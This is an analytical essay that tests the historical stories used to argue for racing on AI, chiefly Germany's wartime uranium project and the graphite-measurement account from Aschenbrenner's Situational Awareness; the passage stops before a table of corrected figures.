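# How accurate are the missed-breakthrough stories used to argue for racing on AI

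## What a missed-breakthrough story claims

In a missed-breakthrough story, someone refuses or ignores a new technology and loses to a rival as a result. Familiar examples involve the Ottoman Empire and the printing press, Napoleon and the steamship, Kodak and the digital camera, and wartime Germany and the atomic bomb. People who want artificial intelligence (AI) to develop faster tell these stories to warn that a country or company that hesitates now will lose in the same way.

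The warnings belong to a wider argument about rivalry, mostly between the United States and China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes an American narrative in which the race has already begun. It cites the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which in 2024 called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. It also quotes President Donald Trump: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" If he is right, refusing AI would be a very serious mistake, so it is natural to look at how earlier refusals turned out.

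Martin and Halina point out in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* that people who invoke famous episodes hope to borrow their authority. The comparison then limits the terms in which everyone discusses the new problem, so it is worth examining carefully.

### Four claims about the past

*World's first AI minister likens risk of overregulation to calligraphers* (Hetzner, 2023) reports a short version of the story that Omar Al Olama, the United Arab Emirates' minister for AI, told at a business conference in Abu Dhabi in November 2023. In his telling, calligraphers asked the Ottoman sultan to protect their jobs from the printing press, and religious scholars warned that people would print fake versions of the Quran. The sultan's advisers said that nobody knew what the machine would do, and proposed to ban it, watch what happened to other societies and then reconsider. "The Middle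 East banned it for 200 years," Al Olama said, and according to Hetzner's article the empire forfeited its place as a leading centre of culture. Al Olama likened these fears to present fears about job losses, misinformation and the unknown effects of AI. He warned that governments that overregulate AI risk grave and lasting consequences.

Anyone who tells this story makes four claims about the past: the Ottomans refused the press, they were wrong to refuse it, they lost standing as a result, and this generally happens to societies that turn down a powerful technology. The episode has no bearing on AI without the last claim, but tellers often leave it unspoken, as Al Olama did. Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, came closer to stating it. In *Peter Kyle's Mansion House speech 2025*, Kyle (2025) described how the Soviet Union lost the microchip race to Silicon Valley, then said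 that "history is repeating itself in the development of AI".

Each claim becomes a question that fits any case of the kind:

1. Did the loser refuse the technology?
2. Was the refusal a mistake, given what people knew at the time?
3. Did the refusal cause the loss?
4. Is the case typical?

"Refused" can mean an outright ban, a postponement, a smaller budget than the inventor wanted, or a bet on a competing design. Even in Al Olama's version, the advisers recommend waiting and taking a second look later. Some stories used as warnings contain no refusal at all. In Kyle's story, Soviet officials wanted microchips badly. They got hold of an American prototype, the official in charge ordered his engineers to copy it "one-for-one", and the plan was to do what America had done, only faster. Kyle blamed the defeat on imitation without domestic research. He may well be right, but his story doesn't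 warn against hesitation, because the Soviets were already hurrying.

If the loser did refuse, the next question is whether a sensible person with the same information would have done otherwise. If not, the story is about bad luck. It may still be instructive in other ways, but a minister or chief executive can't learn from it how to decide better.

A causal claim depends on a counterfactual, which is a claim about what would have happened if one thing had been different. Blaming Ottoman decline on the refusal of the printing press implies that the empire would have kept its place, or much more of it, if it had adopted the press. Nobody can observe that outcome. Causation is also a matter of degree, since a refusal can hasten a loss that was coming anyway.

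Typicality matters because the teller is using a past failure to advise people now. A historian who only wants to explain why one company failed doesn't need to show that its case was typical.

The same questions apply to stories used to argue for caution, in which someone rushes into a new technology and harm follows. People who use these stories also need to show that the person did rush, that rushing was a mistake given what they knew at the time, that it caused the harm, and that rushing usually ends that way.

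### The step from history to AI

Even if all four answers are yes, the teller still has to add a fifth step, that AI developers should therefore go faster. This step is a recommendation, not a claim about the past, and it varies in strength. Al Olama's advice was mild. He wanted governments to take a moderate position, train officials to regulate well, and help workers retrain or retire early. Senator Ted Cruz went further in 2025. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes his statement that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations".

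Racing, at the far end, means developing a technology as fast as possible to have it before a rival, and accepting extra cost or risk to do so. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) similarly defines an actor as racing to AGI when its main goal in decisions about AI development is to get there before others, and takes this to involve a willingness to give up some safety for competitive advantage. On 9 January, for example, the US Department of War (2026) sent its senior leaders an AI strategy headed "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance". In it, according to Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told commanders to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". (Alignment means getting an AI system to act as its designers and users intend.) Some experimental evidence also suggests that competition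 itself pushes people to trade safety for speed. In the game described in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who lagged behind their opponent were more likely to choose unsafe development.

The race is over frontier AI, the most capable general AI models at a given time. Some writers include danger in the definition. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) uses the term only for highly capable models that could pose a severe risk to public safety. The first definition is better for examining these stories because it leaves open how dangerous the models are, which is one of the points the two sides dispute.

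History can give only limited support to the fifth step. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, list four assumptions behind the case for it: AGI is feasible soon; controlling it while competitors do not gives a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate everyone else; national security depends on who gets that advantage; and some rival is already racing or is likely to. These assumptions are about AI and present-day governments. A past case in which a technical lead turned into military power might slightly support the idea of a decisive advantage, but the history of printing presses or cameras can't show whether China is racing to AGI.

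Al Olama's story is also about adopting a technology, whereas a race to AGI is an attempt to be first to build one. The Ottomans in his story declined to adopt the printing press when their rivals were already using it. Someone could accept the whole story and conclude only that governments should adopt AI quickly once it works.

### How a true story can fail as an argument

Here is an invented case:

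*A mill owner turned away a salesman who offered her a new kind of loom.*
*Her neighbour bought one, and five years later her mill had closed.*

Both lines can be true and still leave out facts that would change a listener's conclusion. Most looms of that make may have jammed within a month, so that she judged well on what she knew. Her mill may have closed because the river that drove it dried up, and fifteen of the twenty other mills that bought the loom may have gone bankrupt. A listener who hears only the two lines will conclude that mill owners should buy new looms, but one who also hears these facts will probably conclude the opposite.

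The argument depends on what the teller left out, so checking the facts the teller mentions is not enough. Listeners tend to fill those gaps in predictable ways. One is through hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know an outcome to judge it more foreseeable than it was. *Postdiction* calls this bias robust and hard to correct. In its historical example, people later overestimated how well they had predicted the restoration of US-China relations around President Nixon's visit. Similarly, someone who knows that a machine caught on has trouble seeing it as a buyer would have, with no way to know.

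Outcome bias is judging a decision by how it turned out rather than by what the decision-maker could have known. It often occurs alongside hindsight bias, which distorts people's sense of the odds, but someone with outcome bias may know the exact odds and still rate a decision lower because it ended badly. To separate the two, Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave people both the probabilities a decision-maker had faced and the result, and found that they still rated the thinking as better when the result was good. The business scholar Jerker Denrell, in an article from Stanford Graduate School of Business (2004), said that people talking about companies take a good outcome as a sign of "visionary management" and a bad one as a sign of recklessness, even when the behaviour was essentially the same.

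Survivorship bias is drawing conclusions only from cases that passed some filter. In these stories, the cases are technologies that succeeded and that people remember. The teller also selects within each case. One Useful Thing's *When Survivorship Bias meets Superstitious Learning* reports a study by George Lifchits and colleagues, who observed that most press stories about company founders feature founders who succeeded and attribute their success to one or two factors. Missed-breakthrough stories treat failure in much the same way, with the teller picking a famous loser and then one decision out of everything the loser did.

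A faulty story can still be useful. Hatz reviewed 43 works that compare AI with nuclear technology and found that the comparison was often useful even when the two did not match closely. It supplied concepts, helped people avoid approaches that had failed, and made unusual policies thinkable. A missed-breakthrough story can likewise remind a government that refusal has downsides, but the government needs evidence to judge how large or likely they are.

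### What each kind of evidence can settle

Archives are the best source on refusal and mistake. Minutes, letters, budgets and laboratory reports from before the outcome show what people decided and the reasons they gave. Baron and Hershey accept that a bad result can be fair evidence of a bad decision when the judge does not know what the decision-maker knew. Once documents supply that information, the outcome adds no evidence about the quality of the decision. Still, records go missing, officials write with their superiors in mind, and participants who write memoirs afterwards know how things ended.

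Archives can only partly show whether rejecting a technology caused a loss. The philosopher Toby Ord pointed out in his work on the atomic bomb that history offers no direct counterfactuals. Hatz repeats this point, along with the related worry that each such episode is a sample of one. Researchers can still look for something else that would have produced the loss anyway, such as a shortage of money or materials, or for a comparable actor who accepted the technology and still lost. What they find can make a causal claim weaker or stronger, but it can't prove the claim.

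Counting cases can help show whether a missed-breakthrough story is typical, but not whether a particular refusal was sensible. A useful count includes refusals that turned out well and technologies that went nowhere, because a collection of famous losers cannot show how often refusing leads to loss. The way cases are chosen can change the result. The political scientist Barbara Geddes retested the arguments of three highly regarded studies of comparative politics on cases chosen without regard to outcome. She reports in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* that the conclusions differed from the originals in all three. It can also be hard to decide what belongs in the count, which could cover every technology a government ever turned down, only military ones, or only those that experts at the time thought promising. *Insights and Pitfalls* finds that scholarly disputes over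 selection bias sometimes stall over the appropriate frame of comparison.

Psychological experiments show how people misjudge past decisions in general. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, participants put the likelihood of an outcome at about 61% on average when told to judge in hindsight and about 50% when told to judge in foresight, a real but limited shift. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, which tracks attempts to repeat the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff's 1975 experiment on hindsight, lists one success and two failures. Outcome bias has held up better in at least one large test. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated Baron and Hershey's first experiment and again found the effect. Such experiments can give a reason to go back to the documents, but they can't establish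 that a particular minister or historian misjudged a particular case.

Speeches, essays and hearings show how people use the stories, but seldom whether the stories change anything. The UK's technology secretary, Kendall (2026), said in *Liz Kendall's speech at AI Adoption Summit* that her government was "determined to win for Britain on AI". The transcript shows that a minister argued for AI in the language of winning, but not what had persuaded the government, and a speaker can easily settle on a policy first and look for a story afterwards. Influence is hard to establish even for texts that many people in government are said to have read. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay on the coming decade of AI warned that the free world's survival was at stake in the race to AGI, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say only that it has "reportedly been influential in US policy circles". Better evidence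 would be a memo in which an official changes position and gives the story as the reason, or drafts of a decision from before and after someone told the story.

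## Why Germany built no atomic bomb

In the usual telling, German chemists discovered nuclear fission, Germany's leaders failed to see its value, and the United States took it up and won the war. Germany did start with advantages. The Atomic Heritage Foundation lists a head start over the Americans, some of the world's best scientists, a strong industrial base and the interest of military officers. The case is unusually easy to check because Allied investigators collected about 400 secret German reports at the end of the war.

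### Two routes to a bomb

In December 1938 the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann bombarded uranium with neutrons and found barium, an element about half as heavy. Their former colleague Lise Meitner, in exile in Sweden, and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split. Each split releases energy and a few more neutrons, which can split further nuclei. If enough of them do, the result is a chain reaction, which produces steady heat in a reactor if it is slow and an explosion in a bomb if it is very fast.

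Natural uranium cannot explode because only 0.7% of it is uranium-235, which splits easily, and almost all the rest is uranium-238, which tends to absorb neutrons. One way to make a bomb is to separate out nearly pure uranium-235. This process, called enrichment, is very hard because the two forms are chemically identical and differ in mass by little more than 1%.

The other way starts with a reactor that runs on natural uranium. The reactor needs a moderator, such as graphite or heavy water, to slow the neutrons so that the chain reaction can continue. Some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium, which physicists at the time called element 94. Plutonium also splits easily, and chemists can separate it from uranium.

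### The uranium project, 1939 to 1945

In April 1939 Paul Harteck, a physical chemist in Hamburg, wrote to Army Ordnance, the German army's weapons office, that fission might yield a powerful explosive. Two Göttingen physicists alerted the research ministry at about the same time. On 24 April Abraham Esau of the Reich Research Council, a civilian body, held the meeting that founded the Uranverein, or "uranium club". Harteck wrote partly to get research funding. *The Peculiarities of the German Uranium Project (1939–1945)* (Popp and de Klerk, 2023) quotes him as saying that there was no support for scientific research in those days.

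When war broke out, Army Ordnance took charge of the work, appointed one of its own physicists, Kurt Diebner, to run it, and asked Werner Heisenberg, a Nobel laureate, to set out the theory. Heisenberg delivered two secret reports, in December 1939 and February 1940. The historian Mark Walker writes in *Eine Waffenschmiede?* (2005) that Heisenberg concluded nearly pure uranium-235 was the only way to make explosives several powers of ten stronger than existing ones. Heisenberg gave most of his attention to reactors.

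Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a younger colleague of Heisenberg's, identified the plutonium route to a bomb in July 1940. He reasoned that a reactor would turn uranium-238 into a new element that could serve as an explosive. Within a year he applied for a patent that proposed bringing enough of the element together "in a bomb".

Small groups in Leipzig, in Berlin and at an army site built model reactors to measure how neutrons behaved in different arrangements. These models were too small to sustain a chain reaction. The army had chosen heavy water over graphite as the moderator, and the only large plant making heavy water was in occupied Norway.

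In the winter of 1941 the German advance into the Soviet Union stalled, and the army began to sort its research by how soon it would be useful. On 5 December Army Ordnance called in the directors of the institutes and asked, for the first time, when the new weapons would be ready and whether they could affect the outcome of the war. Popp and de Klerk report that the army wanted results within about nine months. Heisenberg had just estimated that a first reactor alone would need 5 to 10 tonnes each of heavy water and uranium metal. He did not expect Germany to produce heavy water on a large scale in 1942 without many more workers.

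Diebner and his colleagues reviewed the project in a long report in February 1942. They guessed that a bomb would need 10 to 100 kg of explosive material, and noted that nobody could test the plutonium route until a reactor was running. Army Ordnance concluded that neither side would win this war with nuclear weapons, and it returned the project to the Reich Research Council.

The scientists now had to find new patrons. The army had called up Harteck and Weizsäcker, and colleagues needed good connections to get the orders reversed. On 26 February Heisenberg lectured to leading figures from politics and industry. He compared the neutrons in uranium to a population, with fissions as marriages and absorptions as deaths. He told them that pure uranium-235 would be an explosive of unimaginable effect but very hard to obtain. A working reactor, he said, would offer an easier route to an explosive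 by producing element 94.

On 4 June 1942 Heisenberg spoke to Albert Speer, the armaments minister. A small assembly in Leipzig, with about 150 litres of heavy water and 600 kg of uranium, had just produced more neutrons than the experimenters fed into it, and Heisenberg thought that one three to six times as wide would run by itself. He said only that the reactor might "one day" lead to explosives. But he warned that many of the best American laboratories were working on the problem, and that if the war lasted several more years, nuclear energy might suddenly decide it.

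Speer left the meeting believing that no bomb would be ready in time. He later recalled that "the physicists themselves didn't want to put much into it" and that the technology for production was at least two years off even with full support, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation. The project continued after this meeting, although some accounts say it ended there. Walker writes in a summary for the Deutsches Museum that Speer strongly supported the research afterwards. Speer offered to have large cyclotrons built, particle accelerators that could have made traces of plutonium for study, but Heisenberg declined, citing a lack of experience.

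A fire destroyed the Leipzig assembly the same month. In February 1943 Norwegian commandos wrecked the heavy-water section of the Norwegian plant, and Allied bombers attacked the plant repeatedly. The last experiment took place in spring 1945 at Haigerloch, where Heisenberg's group had moved from Berlin. It used about 1.4 tonnes of heavy water but fell short of a self-sustaining chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's group in Chicago had achieved in December 1942.

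### The scale of the two projects

The Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, formally began in August 1942, two months after Heisenberg spoke to Speer. The figures below come from Popp and de Klerk and from a later study by Popp, de Klerk and Reed, *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?* (2026).

| | Uranium project | Manhattan Project |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | about 10 million marks | about 2 billion dollars |
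| Workforce | fewer than 100 | about 125,000 at its peak in 1944 |
| Uranium metal | about 14 tonnes made in the whole war | 100 tonnes in one early reactor |
| Chain reaction | none | December 1942 |
| Largest reactors | none running | three of 250 megawatts each |

Popp and de Klerk estimate that the American program spent 1,000 times as much as the German one. At the 1940 exchange rate of 2.5 marks to the dollar, the ratio is closer to 500, which is still a very large gap. Electricity for a single American enrichment plant cost nearly 8 million dollars, about twice the entire German budget at that rate. Three people ran Heisenberg's experiments in Leipzig: the physicist Robert Döpel, his wife, who was a lawyer, and one technician.

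Germany could afford to spend more on a weapon it believed in. It spent about 2 billion marks on the V-2 long-range rocket, roughly as heavy a burden on its economy as the Manhattan Project was on America's. Lack of money therefore doesn't fully explain the small budget of its atomic program.

### What the Farm Hall recordings can show

From July 1945 to January 1946 the British held ten German scientists at Farm Hall, an English country house, and secretly recorded their conversations. Heisenberg, Hahn, Harteck, Diebner and Weizsäcker were among them. On 6 August they learned that the Americans had dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima. The *Transcript of Surreptitiously Taped Conversations among German Nuclear Physicists at Farm Hall*, from German History in Documents and Images, records their reactions.

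Heisenberg at first refused to believe the news. The scientists then argued about why they had not built a bomb themselves. Weizsäcker proposed that "all the physicists didn't want to do it, on principle", and that they would have succeeded if they had all wanted Germany to win. Hahn replied that he didn't believe that, though he was thankful they had failed. Erich Bagge, a younger physicist who had worked on enrichment, later told Diebner privately that Weizsäcker's claim was absurd, and that it might be true of Weizsäcker but not of everyone. Heisenberg said they would not have had the "moral courage" to ask the government in spring 1942 for 120,000 men. He meant the nerve to demand so much for an uncertain result, though out of context the phrase can sound like a scruple about the bomb.

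The transcripts have serious gaps. Ryan Dahn explains in *The elusive truth of Farm Hall* (Physics Today, 2022) that the listeners reused the discs after transcribing them, wrote down in full mainly the parts of technical interest, and kept almost none of the original German. The speakers also already knew how the war and the American project had ended, so hindsight affected what they said about 1942. They had reputations to protect, and within two days they had agreed on a memorandum stating that a bomb had not seemed feasible with the means available in Germany. Max von Laue, the only one of the ten who had not worked on the project, later called this account the *Lesart*, or "version".

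The recordings are better evidence of what the men knew than of their motives. Their shock would have been hard to fake, so they very likely knew nothing of the American success and thought they were ahead. Their quarrel is also evidence against a wartime pact to keep the bomb from Hitler. If all ten had shared such a plan, Weizsäcker would probably not have needed to suggest it to the others as an explanation, or met so much disagreement when he did.

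### Why the project stayed small

The journalist Robert Jungk's *Brighter than a Thousand Suns* (1956) popularized the idea that the physicists held back for moral reasons. Thomas Powers revived it in *Heisenberg's War* (1993), which portrays Heisenberg as denying Hitler the bomb. The best wartime evidence for it is an April 1941 letter from Rudolf Ladenburg, a German physicist in America. Ladenburg passed on a message from Berlin that Heisenberg was delaying the work as much as he could because he feared the results of success. The word "bomb" also nearly disappears from the Berlin institute's official papers after August 1941.

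Walker examined the records of Heisenberg's work and found no delay, though he grants that Heisenberg did not push for weapons as hard as he could have. Heisenberg's 1942 lectures are also a problem for Powers's account. If Heisenberg was determined to keep the bomb from the Nazi leadership, he had little reason to describe it to them so vividly, unless he needed their money badly enough to take the risk. Jungk later called his own book an example of wishful thinking.

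Other testimony is no clearer. Paul Rosbaud, a science editor in wartime Germany, told American investigators that Heisenberg had belonged to a group of scientists who promised colleagues abroad to stick to basic research. Yet according to a seminar paper by Noll (2013), *An Explosive of Quite Unimaginable Force*, Rosbaud told relieved physicists in 1942 that they would have handed Hitler the bomb on a silver platter if they had known how to build it. Even Klaus Gottstein's recent defence of Heisenberg gives a practical reason for the decision, which is that the industrial cost was too great for wartime.

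Samuel Goudsmit, the physicist who led the American investigation of the German project, argued in *Alsos* (1947) that Heisenberg and his colleagues had not understood how a bomb works. Considerable evidence supports him. A bomb depends on fast neutrons in nearly pure material, but Heisenberg's early reports treated it more or less as a reactor that runs out of control. At Farm Hall, he at first badly miscalculated the critical mass, the smallest amount of uranium-235 that will explode. He also believed, dangerously, that a reactor would always regulate itself.

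But the 1942 estimate of 10 to 100 kg was in the right range. By mid-August 1945 the Americans had made about 70 kg of enriched uranium, enough for one Hiroshima-type bomb. In *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, Walker attributes much of the confusion at Farm Hall to how little news the scientists had and their desperate wish not to have been outdone. Ignorance of bomb physics also can't explain why the project never produced a working reactor. That required much less of this knowledge, but a great deal more heavy water than the project had.

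Walker argues that until late 1941 most Germans expected to win soon, so nobody in power saw a need for a weapon that was years away, and that once the war turned, the army could not spare the resources. In between, the scientists did what they could with the materials they had. Heisenberg gave a similar account after the war, in a passage reprinted in Europhysics News (2007). He wrote that even in 1942 the leadership expected the war to be decided soon and forbade large projects without quick returns. He had an interest in saying so, but the army's questions in December 1941 and its withdrawal soon afterwards support his account.

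Walker is less convincing when he calls the German and American projects comparable until the summer of 1942. Both detected neutron multiplication at about that time, but Fermi's assembly contained some 32 tonnes of graphite, while the Leipzig assembly had about 140 kg of heavy water. The gap in theory may have been even wider. Cameron Reed, a physicist and co-author of the 2026 study, objects in his review *Mark Walker, Hitler's Atomic Bomb* (2025) that by the end of 1941, British and American reports had examined critical mass, explosive yield, triggering and the danger of a premature explosion. He sees nothing equivalent in the German work.

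Popp and de Klerk go further and deny that there was a bomb programme. Their evidence is mostly that necessary work was never done. The February 1942 report praises element 94 as an explosive in its introduction and conclusion, but the technical chapters, which draw on about 135 secret reports, contain no work on it. Germany had no cyclotron of useful size until 1944. About 370 tonnes of uranium oxide reached Germany from Belgium, but none of it went to the project. In spring 1940, Harteck borrowed 15 tonnes of dry ice for a cheap test of a chain reaction. He needed at least 12 tonnes of uranium oxide, but Diebner and Heisenberg let him have only 185 kg.

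In 2023 Popp and de Klerk concluded that such a consistent pattern could not be chance. In their view the scientists, and even Army Ordnance, avoided any visible success that might tempt politicians to order a bomb. The list is strong evidence that no bomb programme existed, but weaker evidence of a deliberate strategy to avoid one. Rivalry between Diebner and Heisenberg, secrecy between the groups and a small budget could have produced much the same record. Ordinary fear could have done so too. Esau warned colleagues that talk of a bomb might put them behind barbed wire until they delivered one, and Bagge said at Farm Hall that if Germany had spent 10 billion marks without success, the physicists would have lost their heads. Popp and de Klerk were more cautious by 2026, when they wrote with Reed that the physicists' reasons were a matter for speculation. They also defended the choice of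 heavy water, which they had earlier found suspicious.

Popp and colleagues still disagree with Walker, partly over the word "try". Walker accepts that the Nazi state did not try, if trying means an industrial-scale effort, but holds that the scientists did, if it means working as hard as they could with what they had. Popp and colleagues accept the first claim and reject the second. Their argument is stronger where the bomb is concerned, because working out the physics of an explosion required little more than paper and time, and hardly anyone worked on it.

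### Could a crash programme have worked?

Popp and colleagues used the actual costs and schedules of the Manhattan Project to estimate what Germany might have managed, and they rule out a uranium bomb. The American enrichment complex at Oak Ridge cost about 1.2 billion dollars, roughly three times as much as the V-2 by their conversion, and eventually used nearly 1% of the electricity generated in the United States. Germany generated less than a third as much electricity as the United States, and Allied bombers could hardly have missed such a large site.

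Plutonium was cheaper. The American plant at Hanford cost about 390 million dollars, roughly half the burden of the V-2. In 2023 Popp and de Klerk estimated the cost of the first German bombs at only about 100 million marks. Dividing the American investment by a year's output of bombs gives a similar figure, but a country that wants a single bomb still has to build the whole plant.

The harder problem was scale. A reactor running on natural uranium makes about three-quarters of a gram of plutonium a day for each megawatt of power, and the Nagasaki bomb contained about 6.3 kg. A 100-megawatt reactor would have needed around 80 days to make that much. The first American heavy-water reactor, which started up in 1944, ran at 0.3 megawatts and would have needed more than seventy years. It held about 6.3 tonnes of heavy water, more than four times as much as Heisenberg had in his last experiment.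 Norway's heavy-water plant would have taken about three years to produce that amount, even at the 180 kg a month that Harteck's improved process eventually reached.

German engineers would then have had to extract the plutonium from intensely radioactive fuel, probably in caverns, and learn to shape a metal nobody had yet seen. Finally, they would have had to compress it with explosives timed to within about a millionth of a second, where Germany's experience with shaped charges might have helped.

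Popp and colleagues conclude that a few plutonium bombs might have been possible, with a low chance of success, if a determined programme had begun by about mid-1940. Their estimate assumes that the bombs had to be ready in 1944, in time to change the course of the war. A deadline of May 1945, when Germany surrendered, is only slightly easier to meet. The Americans took 35 months from the formal start of the Manhattan Project to their first test, in July 1945. If Speer had ordered a bomb in June 1942 and Germany had matched that pace, its first one would have been ready in May 1945. The American pace also depended on three years of earlier research, an economy more than twice the size of Germany's and factories safe from bombing.

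### Whether Germany refused, and whether it was wrong to

The army paid for the research for more than two years, then declined to expand it and passed it on, and Speer kept it going. "Refused" is too strong a word, because nobody proposed a bomb programme that could be turned down. Bagge made the same point at Farm Hall when he said that no one could blame Speer, since none of the scientists had forced a bomb programme through.

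Germany's decision not to expand its nuclear program looks sound given what people knew in early 1942. Army Ordnance judged that nuclear weapons would not decide the war for either side, which proved right for the war in Europe. The Americans reached the opposite conclusion at around the same time. Reed writes in his review that they expected nuclear weapons could be decisive if the war went on for long. Both governments may have judged well, because the United States had the money and safe territory for a project that was unlikely to succeed, while Germany was running short of both.

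Germany's failure in 1940 to calculate how a bomb would work is a better candidate for a mistake. In March of that year Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, did this in a few days for a bomb of nearly pure uranium-235. They seriously underestimated the critical mass, but the essential physics was right, and their work gave the British government a basis for action. No German official asked for a similar calculation and no German physicist volunteered one. The omission is hard to defend, since the calculation would have taken very little effort. Still, an accurate answer might have persuaded the army that it could not build a bomb. With France beaten that June, few people in Berlin were looking for a weapon that would take four years.

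### Whether the missing bomb lost Germany the war

Germany surrendered on 8 May 1945, more than two months before the first atomic bomb test. The Allies defeated it with conventional forces, so its defeat doesn't fit the usual missed-breakthrough story, in which a country is harmed by a rival's use of the new technology.

The story can hold only if a German bomb would have prevented Germany's defeat. The men at Farm Hall doubted that. Karl Wirtz, who had run the Berlin reactor experiments, said that Germany would have obliterated London but would not have conquered the world, and that the Allies would then have dropped bombs on Germany. Weizsäcker thought that if Germany had made an effort like the American one, the Allies would have smashed the factories first. Harteck thought a bomb might have given Germany a basis for negotiation, though not for Hitler. They all had reasons to make their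 failure look harmless, and nobody can rule out that several bombs in the summer of 1944 would have disrupted the invasion of France or forced talks. But Germany would have needed a programme that began four years earlier and then went almost perfectly.

Germany did invest heavily in one new weapon, the V-2 rocket. According to Popp and colleagues, Speer committed to it only after the June 1942 meeting convinced him that a bomb was hopeless. Some 60,000 concentration camp inmates and forced labourers worked on the rockets, and about a third of them died. The factories built more than 600 rockets a month, but Germany still lost the war. A plutonium programme would have competed for the same money and labour, and Heisenberg believed the strain would have made Germany lose sooner.

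## Whether a graphite measurement doomed the German reactor

Germany's last reactor experiment failed because it had too little heavy water. According to one popular explanation, Germany needed heavy water because a physicist had mismeasured graphite. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, tells this story in *Situational Awareness*, his June 2024 essay series on the race to AGI.

In Aschenbrenner's version, Enrico Fermi measured how readily graphite absorbs neutrons at Columbia University in 1940 and found that it could serve as a moderator. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard pressed him to keep the result secret, and Fermi lost his temper but eventually agreed. Early in 1941 Walther Bothe made the same measurement in Heidelberg, got it wrong, and concluded that graphite absorbed too many neutrons. With no American figure to check against, the Germans turned to heavy water,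 which Aschenbrenner calls "a decisive wrong path that ultimately doomed the German nuclear weapons effort".

He uses the story to argue that American AI labs should guard their secrets from China. His argument is about how to win a race, but he would accept security measures that slowed American research by 10%, and he wants a lead of a year or two partly to leave time for making AI safe.

### How boron spoils graphite

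A moderator slows neutrons through repeated collisions, which makes them much more likely to split uranium-235. It must absorb very few neutrons, because a reactor running on natural uranium has hardly any to spare.

Physicists express the chance that a nucleus will scatter or capture a passing neutron as a cross-section, the target area that the nucleus presents for that event. The unit is the barn, 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres, and a millibarn is a thousandth of that. Park, Herzele and Koeth (2025), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, put carbon's cross-section for slow neutrons at 4.93 barns for scattering and 3.15 millibarns for capture. A slow neutron therefore bounces off carbon about 1,600 times, on average, before carbon captures it.

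Boron's capture cross-section under the same conditions is 619 barns, so one boron atom captures as many neutrons as almost 200,000 carbon atoms. The graphite that Bothe tested contained about seven boron atoms for every million carbon atoms, and about one cadmium atom for every ten million. Their contributions to the average capture per atom are roughly:

- carbon: 3.15 millibarns
- boron: 7 ÷ 1,000,000 × 619 barns = 4.33 millibarns
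- cadmium: 1 ÷ 10,000,000 × 2,500 barns = 0.25 millibarns

The total is about 7.7 millibarns. This tiny amount of boron captures more neutrons than all the carbon does.

### Bothe's experiment

Werner Heisenberg had estimated in December 1939 that carbon's capture cross-section was 3 millibarns, which would make a carbon reactor just about possible. In April 1940 Karl-Heinz Höcker, another physicist on the project, calculated that a layered reactor of uranium and carbon would stop multiplying neutrons if the cross-section reached 7.8 millibarns. After his first test that June, which used rather impure graphite, Bothe thought that pure carbon might capture even fewer neutrons than Heisenberg had assumed, and he recommended assembling a carbon reactor immediately.

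In January 1941 Bothe and his colleague Peter Jensen tried again with electrographite from Siemens Plania, probably the purest carbon made in bulk in Germany. They built a sphere of it 110 cm across, put a neutron source in the middle and lowered the sphere into a tank of water. They measured the density of slow neutrons at several points, with and without a layer of cadmium around the sphere. The cadmium kept slow neutrons in the water from entering the sphere, so the difference between the two sets of readings showed how far those neutrons got before the graphite captured them.

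From this Bothe and Jensen worked out the diffusion length, L, a measure of how far slow neutrons spread through a material. It came to 36 cm, when Heisenberg's figures implied 61. The capture cross-section, σₐ, follows from the formula

σₐ = 1 / (3N²σₛL²)

where N is the number of atoms in a given volume and σₛ is the scattering cross-section. For the Siemens graphite it gives 9.2 millibarns.

To see how much of the extra capture came from impurities, they burned 3.6 kg of the graphite and tested the 3.3 g of ash. If impurities had caused all of it, the ash should have absorbed about 25% of the neutrons reaching it, but it absorbed only 7%. They concluded that carbon itself had a capture cross-section of about 7.5 millibarns, and that even mineral-free carbon would hardly work as a moderator without enriched uranium.

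The boron had escaped during the burning, as Wilhelm Hanle, a physicist at Göttingen, suggested in April 1941. He had examined the light given off by samples of the Siemens graphite in an electric arc and found between two and ten boron atoms per million, possibly enough to explain the whole discrepancy. By March 1942 he had narrowed the range to between six and eight, about the limit of what his equipment could detect.

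Bothe had understandable reasons for dismissing boron. A colleague had found none in an earlier sample, and Bothe reasoned that anything that survived the graphite furnace, at about 2,400°C, would not boil away in a much cooler fire. The Americans met the same puzzle that month. Fermi burned some of their graphite, and the ash showed less than half the neutron capture he expected. Szilard guessed that boron had evaporated, but Herbert MacPherson, a physicist at the manufacturer National Carbon, thought any such loss would be small. Researchers didn't work out the full mechanism until the 1950s.

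### What the recalculation shows

Park and colleagues translated 13 German documents, most of them secret wartime reports, and compared them with American records. They found that both sides had used a scattering cross-section of about 4 barns, measured at Columbia in 1935, when the true figure is nearly 5. The formula for capture divides by this cross-section, so the error made every capture figure about 20% too high. With the modern value, the figure for Bothe's graphite is 7.7 millibarns instead of 9.2.

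They also simulated a sphere of otherwise pure carbon with the impurities Hanle had measured, and again got 7.7. Air gaps between the blocks can therefore explain little of the result, although Heisenberg blamed them in a 1967 interview.

Their corrections for the main German and American graphites, in millibarns, are:

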